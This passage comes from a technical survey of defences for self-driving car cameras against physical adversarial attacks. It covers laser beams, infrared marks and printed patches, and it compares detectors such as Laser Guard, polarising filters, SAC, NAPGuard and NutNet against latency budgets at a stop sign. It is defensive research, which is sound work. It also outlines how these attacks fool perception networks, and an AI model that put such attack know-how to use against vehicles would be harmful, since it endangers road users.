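The acceptable delay increases sharply with the distance at which an obstacle comes into view. For a car travelling at 50 km/h with a current delay of 33 ms, the formula gives a maximum delay of about 62 ms if a stationary lorry appears 25 m ahead, 116 ms at 30 m and 224 ms at 40 m. Adding a 60 ms defence would bring the total delay to 93 ms, which is too slow at 25 m but acceptable at 30 m and 40 m.

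Hsiao and colleagues tested the model in nine simulated scenarios on a three-lane road, using driving software from the chip maker Nvidia. In the hardest one, the vehicle ahead changes lanes at 40 mph and reveals a stationary obstacle, with traffic on both sides. The car had to process at least 6 frames a second to avoid a collision there, while the minimum in the other scenarios was 3 or lower. The model's estimates were always higher than these minimums, which left a safety margin. Its estimates for the three cameras totalled at most 32 frames a second, or 36% of the 90 that a default system would process at 30 frames per camera. In several scenarios the total was about 10% of the default.

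The 36% is a calculated requirement. The test system could only run all cameras at the same rate, so the researchers never drove a car with each camera at the rate the model recommends. They did show that uniform rates far below 30 frames a second were enough in these scenes.

The model also assumes that perception is correct. In a moving car, it uses the objects that the perception network detects. If an attack hides an object from the network, the model would calculate a longer tolerable delay when the car has less time. Hsiao and colleagues name uncertain perception, hidden objects and objects not yet detected as future work. Engineers can avoid this error by calculating the defence's allowable delay in advance, from recorded or simulated scenes where they know the objects' true positions.

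### Scoring a result at the moment it arrives

Stopping distance gives the cost of delay for one hazard. To measure its effect on perception as a whole, engineers can use streaming evaluation, which Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) introduced in *Towards Streaming Perception*. Ordinary tests compare a detector's result with the frame it came from, however long the computation took. In a streaming evaluation, the test asks at every moment for the latest finished result and compares it with where the objects are by then. If result $j$ is ready at time $s_j$, the one that counts at time $t$ is

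$$\varphi(t) = \max\{\,j : s_j < t\,\}$$

A pedestrian half a metre wide who crosses the road at 1.5 m/s moves 9 cm in 60 ms. The detector's box then overlaps her true position by 69% (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover). The detection counts as correct if the test requires 50% overlap and as wrong if it requires 75%. The car can use its own speed to correct the position of a stop sign, but for the pedestrian it also has to predict where she is going.

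Li and colleagues labelled driving video from one camera at 30 frames a second. Detection scored an average precision of 38.0 in the ordinary test and 6.2 in the streaming one. Tracking, forecasting and better scheduling raised the streaming score to 17.8. Simulating unlimited processors raised it only to 20.3, because the system could then cover every frame but each result was still late.

A processor can sometimes deliver fresher results by waiting for the next camera frame. If it starts a 60 ms check at 0 ms, the latest frame when it finishes was captured at 33.3 ms and is already 27 ms old. Checking that frame at once gives a result based on an image that is 87 ms old by the time the result arrives. Waiting for the next frame delays the result by 7 ms, but the image is then only 60 ms old.

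Under this scoring, a small added delay can have no effect or set the results back a whole frame. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) points out that a detector that finishes within the frame interval is always scored against the next frame, and uses this to train its detector to predict one frame ahead. If a network takes 28 ms, a 3 ms defence keeps it inside the 33.3 ms interval and the score stays the same. A 10 ms defence pushes it past the interval, and each result is then scored against a later frame. Even the 3 ms defence lengthens the stopping distance, so engineers need to calculate that as well as the score.

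*Are We Ready for Vision-Centric Driving Streaming Perception?* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to detectors that locate objects in 3D from six cameras, at 12 frames a second. On a powerful graphics card, detectors that ran at about 10 frames a second lost 6% to 9% of their mean AP, and the slowest ones lost 25% to 38%. BEVFormer, the most accurate detector in the ordinary test, fell behind a faster one when delay was counted. Predicting each object's movement raised BEVFormer's streaming score by 10.9%, with much larger gains for cars and buses than for pedestrians. The prediction took about 10 ms on an ordinary processor. It cannot help with a pedestrian who has just stepped out, or with a sign that an attack has hidden from the start.

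*Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a newer benchmark that lets testers adapt the frame intervals to their hardware. If engineers use this kind of scoring to compare clean recordings with and without the defence, the difference in scores includes the effect of the delay as well as any damage to the images.

### A budget for the car at the stop sign

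For the car approaching the stop sign at 50 km/h, the limit on total delay is the time between finding the sign and having to brake. In the filmed tests described earlier, YOLOv3 found an unattacked sign in every frame within 20 m. The car has to start braking about 15 m from the sign, and it covers the 5 m in between in 360 ms.

The existing pipeline already uses part of the allowable delay. The table includes the shuttles' average computing delay and their 20 ms for the data bus and mechanical parts. It also includes a wait of four more frames after the first detection, on the assumption that the tracker needs five detections, as in the *Zhuyi* tests.

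| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Driving from 20 m to 15 m from the sign | 360 ms |
| Computing, from sensing to command | −164 ms |
| Data bus and start of braking | −20 ms |
| Waiting for four more frames | −133 ms |
| Left for the defence | 43 ms |

A 25 ms check fits, with 18 ms to spare. A 40 ms check fits only if the engineers overlap its stages. On one processor each check would delay the next, and the fifth result would arrive 24 ms too late. A 60 ms check would finish 17 ms too late even with overlapping stages. A heavier car's brakes may also respond more slowly than a light shuttle's, which would leave even less time for the defence.

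The delay budget is very sensitive to speed. At 51 km/h the braking distance is 60 cm longer than at 50 km/h, which leaves no time for the defence. At 49 km/h the time available for it more than doubles, to 94 ms. If the car's map shows a junction ahead, slowing down a little may be a cheaper way to make time for the defence than buying a faster processor.

Engineers could also count from 25 m, where YOLOv3 found the sign in most frames. This would allow another 360 ms of delay, but attacks in those tests worked best at long range, so engineers should not rely on the early frames.

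Average delays can also mislead, because with the shuttles' worst computing delay of 740 ms, the car would run past the line even without a defence. The shuttles have a backup that brakes within 30 ms when radar or sonar detects an obstacle, but neither sensor can read a stop sign. Engineers should therefore repeat the calculation with their own car's slowest frames before allowing any time for the defence. The 100 ms requirement would already rule out a defence on this car, because computing alone takes 164 ms. An engineer who allows the 43 ms anyway needs to check the other situations the car will meet, since a lorry that appears at close range leaves less time than a sign visible from 20 m.

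The limit on frames per second is harder to meet with several cameras. Three cameras at 30 frames a second produce 90 frames, and a 25 ms check on each would take 2.25 seconds of processor time every second, which requires three processors. Checking fewer side-camera frames may be enough, since in simulations by Hsiao and colleagues the side cameras needed at most 2 frames a second, even when a car cut in from the next lane on a bend. Checking every front frame and two frames a second from each side camera takes 850 ms of processor time per second, so one processor could do it.

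The timing is tight, though, because the front camera's check takes 25 ms of every 33.3 ms, which leaves too little time to check a side frame. Each side check therefore makes the next front frame wait about 17 ms, raising its added delay to 42 ms, almost the whole delay budget. A second processor would remove the wait, but it needs power. Yu and colleagues calculated that one extra server, even when idle, would shorten their shuttles' driving time by 0.3 hours per charge. Lin and colleagues found that running everything on graphics processors could cut the driving range of a car with eight cameras by up to 12%.

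These figures assume that the defence has a processor to itself. If it shares one with the perception network, both slow down. On the shuttles, scene understanding took 77 ms when it ran alone on the graphics processor and 120 ms when the software that locates the vehicle ran there too. The extra 43 ms is as much as the defence's entire budget at the stop sign.

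## Detecting laser light with image statistics and optical filters

A laser beam across a stop sign at night is bright, strongly coloured and almost uniform, unlike most things a car's camera records. A defence can look for these properties without a neural network, or it can block the light before it reaches the sensor. Lijun Chi's doctoral thesis, described in Télécom Paris' *PhD defense Lijun Chi* (2025), covers one system of each kind. Laser Guard checks the image, and Laser Shield filters the light.

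### How Laser Guard recognises a laser mark

Chi and Msahli first built a collection of thousands of images attacked with laser beams or spots. The marks covered a large part of the image, contrasted strongly with their surroundings and varied little inside. The low variation probably comes from the camera, which typically stores each colour of a pixel as a number from 0 to 255. An intense beam pushes its own colour close to 255 across most of its width.

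Variance measures how uniform a region is. For $n$ pixels with values $x_i$ and mean $\bar{x}$, it is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

Four pixels inside a green beam might have green values of 250, 252, 251 and 255, which gives a variance of 3.5. Four pixels across the edge of a letter on the sign, with values of 40, 45, 210 and 215, would have a variance of about 7,200.

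Laser Guard applies its statistical test after a preprocessing step that estimates which pixels the laser has lit. Without that step, the variance would reflect the road, trees and sky as well as the beam. Where the check runs also matters, because a laser spot on a distant sign counts as large only in an image cropped to the sign.

The system flags about 70% to 75% of attacked images of street signs, and somewhat more for other objects. Chi and Msahli's headline figures don't include a false alarm rate. A detection rate means little without one, because a detector that flagged three quarters of all images at random would also catch about 75% of the attacked ones.

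### Laser Guard's delay at the stop sign

On average, Laser Guard takes about 24 ms to detect laser spots and 57 ms to detect beams. The car approaching the stop sign at 50 km/h had 43 ms left for a defence. If the check runs before the network, the spot check finishes with 19 ms to spare, but the beam check finishes 14 ms too late.

Laser Guard takes 57 ms per frame. Running it on a separate processor, in parallel with a network that takes 40 ms, would cut the added delay for beams to 17 ms. But that processor could check only 17 or 18 of the 30 frames that arrive each second, so checking every frame would require a second processor for Laser Guard.

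Engineers have to plan for the slower case because they can't know in advance whether an attacker will use a beam or spots. If the two attacks need separate preprocessing and one processor runs both, the total time could reach 81 ms. The published times are averages for attacked images, and the headline figures are given without the processor used. Engineers therefore need to repeat the measurement on clean recordings and on the car's own computer before using the figures.

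Solanki and colleagues combine image statistics with geometric features. Their fixed-setting attacks always add the same bright streaks or neon-green circles. Basic image filters and colour analysis can detect the obvious marks, but the subtler ones require methods that use geometry. For example, geometry could help distinguish a beam from a lamp, since a beam can run straight across the edges of several objects, while a lamp's bright area usually ends at its housing.

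Their detector was over 90% accurate on a compact computer. The fixed settings may have made the task easier, because every attacked image contains a similar mark. The result might therefore not carry over to a laser of another colour or width. The title describes the defence as real-time, but an engineer would need the delay in milliseconds to compare it with the 43 ms budget.

### Blocking the beam with a polariser

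Laser Shield works because the light of many lasers oscillates in one direction, while daylight and lamplight mix many. A polariser lets through the part of each wave that lies along its own axis. If the laser's direction differs from that axis by an angle $\theta$, the height of the wave shrinks by a factor of $\cos\theta$. The intensity of light depends on the square of that height, which gives Malus's law:

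$$I_{\text{out}} = I_{\text{in}}\cos^2\theta$$

A polariser passes all the laser light at 0°, half of it at 45° and 3% at 80°. An ideal polariser blocks all of it at 90°, but the one Zhang and colleagues used has an extinction ratio of 100:1, so about 1% still gets through.

For ordinary light, the directions average out, and about half the light passes at any angle. Turning the polariser therefore changes the brightness of the laser and leaves the rest of the scene almost the same, so the darkest image should be the one with the least laser light in it. To measure darkness, the researchers add up the squared red, green and blue values of all pixels:

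$$E = \sum_{i,j}\left(R_{ij}^2+G_{ij}^2+B_{ij}^2\right)$$

They call this the RGB energy, and it avoids the greyscale formula's low weight for blue. A pure blue pixel with a value of 200 adds 40,000 to the RGB energy. In the greyscale version it adds only about 520, while a green pixel of the same value adds about 13,800. Squaring the values also gives an intense beam more influence than a small change in the surrounding light.

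The polariser turns in small steps through 90° from its current angle, and the camera takes an image at each step. The polariser then returns to the angle with the lowest energy. A 90° sweep can miss the darkest angle, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it is enough because it covers the full range of laser brightness. Under Malus's law, the cycle from brightest to darkest and back takes 180°, so a 90° sweep misses the darkest angle from half of all starting positions. In the worst case, the sweep runs from 45° before the brightest angle to 45° after it, and its best setting still lets half the laser light through.

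The researchers estimated the effect of that in a simulation. Like Duan and colleagues, they drew the laser as a tube of solid colour, on 500 images, and then removed part of its brightness. With 40% of the beam removed, the classifier was right again on 53.5% of the images that the laser had caused it to misclassify. This rose to 76.9% with 60% removed and 87.3% with 80% removed. A sweep of 180° would avoid the problem but take about twice as long.

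### The time a search takes

Zhang and colleagues report a computing time of 0.35 ms for Laser Shield, but this covers only the energy sum for one image. The search also has to wait for the camera to capture an image at each angle. Ten angles at one frame each take a third of a second at 30 frames a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 m. A full 180° sweep in steps of 10° needs 18 frames, or 0.6 seconds, and the car at the stop sign had only about 0.7 seconds to find the sign and start braking. Any time the motor needs to turn and settle adds to the delay.

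Unlike a software check, the filter adds no delay once the search is over, and the network can go on processing frames while the polariser turns. In the researchers' laboratory tests, the classifier was right at 60% of the angles on average, so a car would probably still recognise the sign in some frames of the sweep. The number of frames depends on the sign. The classifier was right at seven of ten angles in one example with a yellow crosswalk sign, and at four of ten in one with a red no-passing sign.

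The search is harder in a moving car because the software compares the energies of images taken at different moments. If an oncoming car's headlights enter the view during the search, they raise the energy, and the software may choose the wrong angle. Some industrial image sensors avoid this problem by using tiny polarisers over neighbouring pixels to capture four angles in one frame, but this lowers the resolution. A statistical check like Laser Guard could also trigger the search, so that the polariser doesn't have to keep turning on an ordinary drive.

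### The laboratory test of Laser Shield

To test the polariser, Zhang and colleagues photographed three real signs in a dark optical laboratory, a blue U-turn sign, a red no-passing sign and a yellow crosswalk sign. They combined each sign with a red, green or blue 200 mW laser from one of three directions, making 27 scenes. They photographed each scene once without the polariser and ten times with it at different angles. Three pictures of the signs without a laser brought the total to 300. They named the dataset LAPA and used ResNet-50 as the classifier.

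They compared Laser Shield with the three general repair methods mentioned earlier. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Rounding to levels 36 apart, for example, removes most changes of two or three units but barely affects a laser that raises a value by 150. Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with others close by. It can break up a fine pattern of noise, but in the middle of a wide beam the neighbouring pixels show the laser too. The diffusion model removes the beam and fills in what was behind it.

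| Method | Attacked images put right | Correct answers preserved | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | 33.3% | 88.9% | 0.66 ms |
| Pixel deflection | 44.4% | 88.9% | 8.1 ms |
| Diffusion repair | 88.9% | 83.4% | 3.5 s |
| Laser Shield | 100% | 100% | 0.35 ms, without the search |

The paper uses "FPR" in the third column for functionality-preserving rate, the share of images that the classifier got right despite the laser and still got right after the defence. A rate of 100% is perfect. Many other security papers use "FPR" for the false positive rate, or false alarm rate, for which lower is better.

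Diffusion repair is the only one of the three alternatives that comes close to the polariser's accuracy, but it takes 3.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 49 m. The gap in accuracy is less certain. All the success rates in the second column are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that the laser fooled the classifier in only 9 or 18 of the scenes. If so, diffusion repair failed on one or two of them. A perfect score on nine scenes is weak evidence of a perfect defence, since a defence that works 72% of the time would achieve it in about one test out of 20.

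The researchers counted an answer as correct if the classifier chose "street sign", the one label it has for all signs. The test therefore shows that the polariser stops the classifier from mistaking a sign for a traffic light or a clock, but not that a car would read the sign correctly.

On the road, the polariser also corrected the classifier's answers for a stop sign, a bicycle lane sign and a parked car. Zhang and colleagues hadn't installed it on a driving system and left the motor and its control for future work.

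### Infrared marks that drivers cannot see

Image sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. Cameras usually have a filter that blocks it to keep colours accurate, but some car cameras lack the filter so that they work better in the dark. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) aimed an infrared laser at road signs from up to 25 m away. Their cameras recorded the reflection as a purple, magenta or orange patch, which covered 7% to 17% of the sign in outdoor tests. With a camera in a car moving at up to 13 km/h, the recognition networks misread the signs in at least 80.5% of frames.

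The researchers also proposed a detector based on speckle, the grain of tiny bright and dark dots that appears when laser light reflects off a rough surface and the reflected waves interfere. Within the box that the object detector has drawn around the sign, a colour mask keeps only the pixels that match the false colours of infrared light. The researchers had measured these for their camera as orange by day and purple at night. The software then smooths the image to separate gradual changes in brightness from abrupt ones between neighbouring pixels. It raises an alarm if abrupt changes fill more than 1% of the region.

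By day, the detector flagged 96% of attacked images and 2.7% of clean ones. At night, it flagged 92% of attacked images and 6.7% of clean ones. Each percentage comes from 75 images, so there were two false alarms by day and five at night. The paper's introduction pairs the daytime 96% with the nighttime 6.7%. If the night false alarm rate held on the road, a car would get one or two false alarms on average in the 22 or so frames it records while approaching a stop sign. An engineer could require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but that won't help if the same sign triggers the alarm in every frame.

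The speckle rule conflicts with one of Laser Guard's regularities, because a speckled mark varies a lot from one pixel to the next, while the visible marks that Chi and Msahli studied varied little. A test for smooth regions could miss an infrared mark, and a test for speckle could miss a saturated visible beam, so a car with an unfiltered camera would need both tests. The colour ranges are also specific to one camera model, so engineers would have to measure them again for another.

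Sato and colleagues also tested whether PatchCleanser, the certified defence based on masking, works against the infrared marks. They simulated the attack on sign-recognition networks and ran PatchCleanser with two mask sizes. With the smaller mask, it certified a wrong answer for an average of 13% of clean images and 54% of attacked ones, and they reported an overall wrong-certification rate of at least 33.5%. In one test, the attack was too weak to fool the network, but PatchCleanser turned every correct answer into a wrong one and certified 90% of those wrong answers.

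PatchCleanser relies on the model giving the same prediction for differently masked copies of an image, which usually works for a dog or a lorry. On a 35 mph sign, though, masks that hide part of the "3" can make the model read several copies as 85. The smaller mask was also narrower than the laser mark, a case the certificate doesn't cover, but this doesn't explain the errors on clean images, which have no laser mark.

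Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, describe a later infrared attack that needs no laser. They shone an ordinary infrared torch through a pattern printed on transparent film. The equipment cost less than $50, and the attack could make the network report a particular wrong sign. They argue that the speckle detector would miss it because torchlight produces no strong speckle. They didn't test this, but their reasoning is physically sound. A polariser wouldn't help much either, since torchlight is largely unpolarised.

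Smoothing the image, another simple repair, also worked poorly. On German sign images with the attack simulated for near darkness, it reduced the attack success rate from 95.2% to between 61.8% and 67.7%. The researchers instead count the shapes in the image, because the projected pattern adds many edges to a sign that normally has few. They use Segment Anything, a large network that divides an image into regions, so their method needs much more computation than a colour mask.

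With a stationary camera and a threshold of 22 shapes, about 2% of attacks succeeded, and no clean image caused an alarm. From a moving car, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 9, and 25.3% of attacks still succeeded. They suggest this was because some signs were up to 30 m away and too small to divide reliably. A threshold tuned on a stationary camera would therefore perform badly on the road, and engineers may need a different one for each distance.

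An infrared filter on the camera would block the light in both attacks, so a carmaker should check whether its camera has one before adding a detector. Filters cost money and make lane markings and other details harder to see in low light, so some manufacturers leave them out. Sato and colleagues recommend either fitting the filter or adding a detector.

### Lamps, glare and unfamiliar marks

The speckle detector needs little data because it uses simple rules, namely the measured colour ranges and a 1% threshold, instead of a trained network. The researchers tested it on 300 images. When it raises an alarm, an engineer can display the pixels that passed the colour mask and see whether they came from a laser or a rusty bolt. Finding the cause of a false alarm takes longer with a neural network that only outputs a score.

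However, a rule flags anything with the properties it looks for. Brake lights, traffic lights and the blue lights of an ambulance are bright, strongly coloured and fairly uniform, and up close they fill a large part of the image. A white sign lit by the car's headlights can also reach the top of the brightness scale. The clean images in the speckle test were crops of signs, so the test gives little indication of how often a street full of lamps would cause alarms. A carmaker could find out by running the check on recordings of ordinary evening drives through a town, where nearly every alarm would be false.

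Glare is a problem for the polariser as well. Light that reflects off a wet road or a windscreen becomes partly polarised. If a wet road fills much of the frame, the lowest energy may occur at the angle that suppresses the reflections, leaving the laser light visible on the sign. Two equally strong lasers polarised at right angles to each other can also cause problems, because half of their combined light gets through at every angle.

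Some laser attacks leave no mark on the sign. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a laser signal to activate an adversarial patch, so that the patch affects only the vehicle the attacker has chosen. The laser points at the camera and distorts the image, and the patch itself contains no laser light, so a test for speckle or for bright, uniform regions on the sign may not detect the attack.

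## Finding and repairing adversarial patches with a second network

Polarisers and laser tests don't work against printed patches such as the one in the L-HAWK attack, and patches vary too much in colour and texture for a simple rule to catch them. Many researchers therefore use a second network to find the patch, which the software then covers or redraws before the perception network runs.

Some of these networks learn what patches look like and may miss a patch unlike those in their training data. Others learn what ordinary images look like, so they can flag new kinds of patch, but they may also flag an unusual advert on the back of a lorry.

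### Marking the patch pixel by pixel

SAC (Segment and Complete) uses a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel in an image, in this case as "patch" or "not patch". Its developers trained the U-Net on images with patches, including images they had altered to make the U-Net itself fail.

The U-Net may mark most of a sticker and leave a strip along one edge, and that strip can be enough to fool the detector. SAC therefore completes the shape. It considers square masks $S$ of different sizes and positions, and counts the pixels in which each one differs from the U-Net's mask $\hat{M}$, written $d_H(\hat{M},S)$. The final mask covers every square that differs by at most $\gamma$ pixels:

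$$M=\bigcup\,\{S : d_H(\hat{M},S)\le\gamma\}$$

If the patch is square and the U-Net mislabels at most $\gamma$ pixels, the patch is one of these squares, so the final mask must cover all of it. SAC then blacks out the masked region. A larger $\gamma$ allows for more U-Net errors but also blacks out more of the scene around the patch.

### Detecting the patch as an object

*NAPGuard* (2024) treats patches as objects to detect, using a separate network that draws boxes around them. The name refers to naturalistic adversarial patches, which resemble something harmless such as a picture of a dog. An added training term makes the network concentrate on the features that make a patch harmful. When the network is in use, a "feature shield" weakens natural-looking features in each image before the search. The paper reports an average improvement of 60.24% in average precision (AP) over earlier methods.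 That figure measures how well the network finds natural-looking patches, not how well the car then finds people.

Ad-YOLO, the retrained detector mentioned earlier, adds a "patch" class to YOLOv2, so the perception network itself finds both people and patches in the same pass. This takes hardly any extra time.

*PBCAT* (2025), a newer method that also retrains the detector, criticises most existing defences for handling only patches, which it calls the simplest form of physical attack. An attacker can instead cover a whole surface, such as a coat, with an adversarial texture. This is a serious problem for masking, because a network that correctly marked the whole coat would black out most of the person wearing it.

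### Using a model of ordinary images

NutNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and rebuilds it from them. Because the network has learned to rebuild only clean images, it should rebuild a patch badly. For a region of $n$ pixels with values $x_i$ and rebuilt values $\hat{x}_i$, the usual measure of the error is

$$e=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

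NutNet's second network might reconstruct four pixels of a dark coat with values of 60, 62, 61 and 63 as 61, 61, 62 and 62, a mean squared error of 1. It might reconstruct four pixels of a patch with values of 20, 230, 45 and 200 as 110, 130, 120 and 125, an error of about 7,300. NutNet fills regions that have a large error with plain grey.

A powerful autoencoder can learn to rebuild almost anything, including patches, and it would then flag nothing. To prevent this, NutNet splits the image into blocks and uses "destructive training", which makes the network good at rebuilding clean images only.

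PAD needs no training on patches. A patch's content usually has little to do with its surroundings, and its texture differs from the rest of the image. To find a patch, PAD combines these two clues with outlines from Segment Anything, the large network that also counted shapes in the infrared tests.

DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step, guided by text prompts. One prompt directs the model to locate the patch and another to redraw what the patch covers. The result looks better than a black or grey rectangle, but that seems to make little difference to detection. When Zheng and colleagues compared black, grey and redrawn fillings across nine defences, black did better than grey and redrawing gave mixed results. These differences were small compared with those between the defences. This is plausible for pedestrians, because a detector can recognise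 someone with a black square on his chest by his head and legs. Masking is riskier for speed limit signs because, as with PatchCleanser, the mask may hide a digit.

### Adding a learned frame

The Universal Defensive Frame surrounds the image with a border of pixels optimised to counteract adversarial patches, without searching for them. Training alternates between strengthening a patch that hides people from the detector and adjusting the frame until the detector finds them again, while keeping detection on clean images intact. A border can counteract a distant patch because the detector combines information from across the image.

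After training, the same frame goes around every image, which takes almost no time. It might fit in space that the car's software already leaves unused, such as the 91 empty rows above and below a wide camera image that has been scaled down to fit a square. But the frame has to be optimised against a particular detector. A carmaker with only a compiled network from a supplier would have to train the frame on a similar detector and check that it still worked on the supplier's. The frame also doesn't alert the car to an attack. Zheng and colleagues left it out of their benchmark, so there is no direct comparison with the other defences here.

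### A common test on photographs of people

Developers of patch defences have often tested them with different patches, detectors and settings. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on the same person-detection test. They used 13 attack methods to make 94 patches, each optimised with full access to one of 11 detectors, and applied each patch to 1,000 images. The images show pedestrians and everyday scenes from two public collections, INRIA-Person and MS COCO, and were not taken from a moving car.

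Most of the patches are hiding attacks, with a copy of the patch on every person in the image. The table gives the AP for people, averaged over the 11 detectors, and the lowest AP for any pairing of detector and attack. A detection needs 50% overlap to count as correct. Zheng and colleagues used Ad-YOLO like the other defences, to mark patches for a different detector, so its score doesn't show how well a car would do with Ad-YOLO as its only detector.

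| Defence | AP under attack | Lowest AP under attack | AP on clean images | Delay per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | 92.70 | – |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | over 1 s |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 44 ms |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 62 ms |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | over 44 ms |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | about 30 s |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 71 ms |

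The patches lowered the detectors' AP by 62 points, and the best three defences recovered about three quarters of that loss. DIFFender's low score may be partly unfair, because the published code was incomplete and Zheng and colleagues had to reconstruct the rest.

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard perform about equally well on average. NutNet does better in the worst case, which matters because an attacker can choose the patch that works best. But it loses 3.3 points on clean images, partly because it mistakes some of the background for patches, while NAPGuard loses almost nothing. If AP could simply be averaged over frames, more than about 85% of them would have to be under attack for NutNet to come out ahead of NAPGuard, and nearly all the frames a car records are clean. A carmaker that chooses NutNet accepts slightly worse detection on every drive in return for better protection on the very rare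 drive where someone has prepared a strong patch.

The best choice also depends on the detector. NAPGuard did better than NutNet on five of the 11 detectors, including a 14-point lead with YOLOv7, and worse on the other six. An engineer would learn more from a test with the car's own detector than from the overall averages.

All 11 detectors are general-purpose networks. The test is harsh because the attackers had full access to the detectors, but it is also lenient because they designed these patches without regard to the defence. When Zheng and colleagues designed patches to fool the defences as well, SAC was among the easiest to bypass.

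### Patches that resemble ordinary pictures

Patches that look like a picture of a dog were hard to find, and NAPGuard was built for them. Under one such attack, GNAP, the undefended detectors had an AP of 73.5. NAPGuard raised this by 7.8 points, NutNet by 7.0 and PAD by 9.7. Under a second, DM-NAP, the undefended AP was 71.2, and NAPGuard raised it by 2.8 points, NutNet by 10.1 and PAD by 13.4. SAC made practically no difference against either attack. Three attacks that don't aim for a natural look cut the undefended AP much further, to between 33.9 and 44.4, so making a patch look natural seems to remove much of its effect.

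Earlier researchers thought natural-looking patches were hard to defend against because their fine detail resembles that of the surrounding scene. Zheng and colleagues measured how much fine detail the patches contain and found little difference between natural-looking and other patches. They also compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features that a trained network extracts. The conspicuous patches were statistically similar to each other, while the natural-looking ones were further away. On this account, a defence fails on natural-looking patches because its training data contained nothing similar.

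One exception supports their explanation. A conspicuous patch made by the TC-EGA method against YOLOv2 got past both NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO, and it too was statistically far from the other patches. If they are right, training on more varied patches should help, and it did in their tests.

Patch shape may also matter. Zheng and colleagues report that NAPGuard does worse on irregular patches because it draws rectangular boxes and was trained only on rectangular patches, but their numbers support this only weakly. With NAPGuard, the AP was 78.5 for a square patch and 74.1 to 77.4 for round, dog-shaped and cartoon-shaped ones, but only 52.2 for a rectangular patch called AdvCloak. With SAC, the AP was 4.2 for AdvCloak and 48.9 for the square patch. The patches came from different attack methods, so their designs probably explain more of these differences than their shapes do.

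### Why finding the patch accurately isn't enough

NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other defence in the benchmark, yet after NutNet's repairs the attacks succeeded less often. The explanation lies partly in how researchers score a mask. They count the pixels that the mask correctly marks as patch (true positives, $TP$), the background pixels it wrongly marks ($FP$) and the patch pixels it misses ($FN$). The score is the overlap measure that detection tests use for boxes, applied to these pixels:

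$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Intersection over union, the overlap between the masked area and the patch divided by their combined area, can give the same score to a defence that masks too much and one that misses most of the patch, although wrongly masked pavement may do no harm. Suppose a patch covers 1,000 pixels. A defence that masks the whole patch and 3,000 pixels of pavement scores 1,000/4,000, or 25%. A defence that masks only 250 pixels of the patch scores 250/1,000, also 25%, but leaves three quarters of the patch visible to the detector.

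PAD tends to mark large areas of background, while SAC tends to make small masks that stay within the patch. In tests with the AdvPatch attack, SAC, PAD and NutNet all had an overlap of about 21%, but the AP for people was 52.4 with SAC, 68.4 with PAD and 72.3 with NutNet. NAPGuard had an overlap of 65.2% and an AP of 74.4.

Even a perfect mask can't recover what the patch covered. As patches grew, the defences found them more easily, but the AP for people fell, probably because a large patch hides so much of a person that too little is left to recognise once the software has blacked out the patch.

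The way researchers combine scores across images also affects the result. Suppose a defence finds 8,000 of the 10,000 pixels of a nearby patch and completely misses a distant patch of 100 pixels, with no false marks in either image. Pooling the pixels of both images gives an overlap of 79%, while averaging the two images' scores gives 40%. For SAC, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard and NutNet, the pooled score was higher, which fits with their finding large patches more easily. A car needs to recognise objects while they are still small and distant, so the average per image is more useful as a warning of missed small patches. Neither score replaces measuring the AP for the objects the car has to see.

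Masks can also cover the wrong thing. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches with a phone and found that PAD, one of the best defences on the digital images, fell behind many of the others because it often mistook people for patches. Defences were weakest when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch head-on. The photographs were taken at 3, 6 and 9 m, but a car needs 15 m to brake from 50 km/h, so the tests show little about the distances at which a defence would have to work.

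The benchmark also includes appearing attacks, in which a patch makes the detector report a person who isn't there. The AP for these false people, where lower is better, was 35.4 on YOLOv2 without a defence. NutNet and PAD reduced it to zero on all six detectors tested, and NAPGuard reduced it to about 1 or less. Ad-YOLO increased it on five of the six because it misclassified the patch as a person and left it in place. Most of the defences that did well against hiding attacks also did well here, which is encouraging for a carmaker worried about fake signs.

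### Comparing the delays with the budget

PAD is too slow for a moving car because it needs 30 seconds per image, in which time a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 400 m. SAC, the fastest of the nine defences that Zheng and colleagues timed, takes 44 ms, which is 1 ms more than the car approaching the stop sign can spare. NutNet takes 71 ms, which is 28 ms too long. At 49 km/h, the car could spare 94 ms, enough for either defence, but with 33.3 ms between frames, SAC would need two processors and NutNet three to check every frame.

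Zheng and colleagues don't name the processor they used, so a difference of 1 ms isn't meaningful. A faster graphics card might bring SAC within the budget, but a small in-car computer would probably take longer. Ad-YOLO adds 62 ms when it runs as a separate network, but most of that delay would disappear if it replaced the car's detector.

Image size matters more. A 1920 by 1080 frame has 12 times as many pixels as a benchmark image. If computing time grew in proportion, NutNet would take about 850 ms on a full frame. Shrinking the frame first makes distant signs tiny, as described earlier. If NutNet worked on blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, a sign shrunk to 9 pixels across would fill less than a tenth of one block, and a patch on it would hardly change the block's error.

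### Repairing and checking cropped signs

A defence that works only on the cropped sign avoids this problem. SafeSign, the repair method in *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition*, is designed for patches of light. Its developers couldn't photograph every possible attack, so they generated images by varying the angle and brightness of clean signs and using a U-Net to draw contamination on them, with masks to control which parts it covered. The repair network learned from pairs of clean and contaminated signs.

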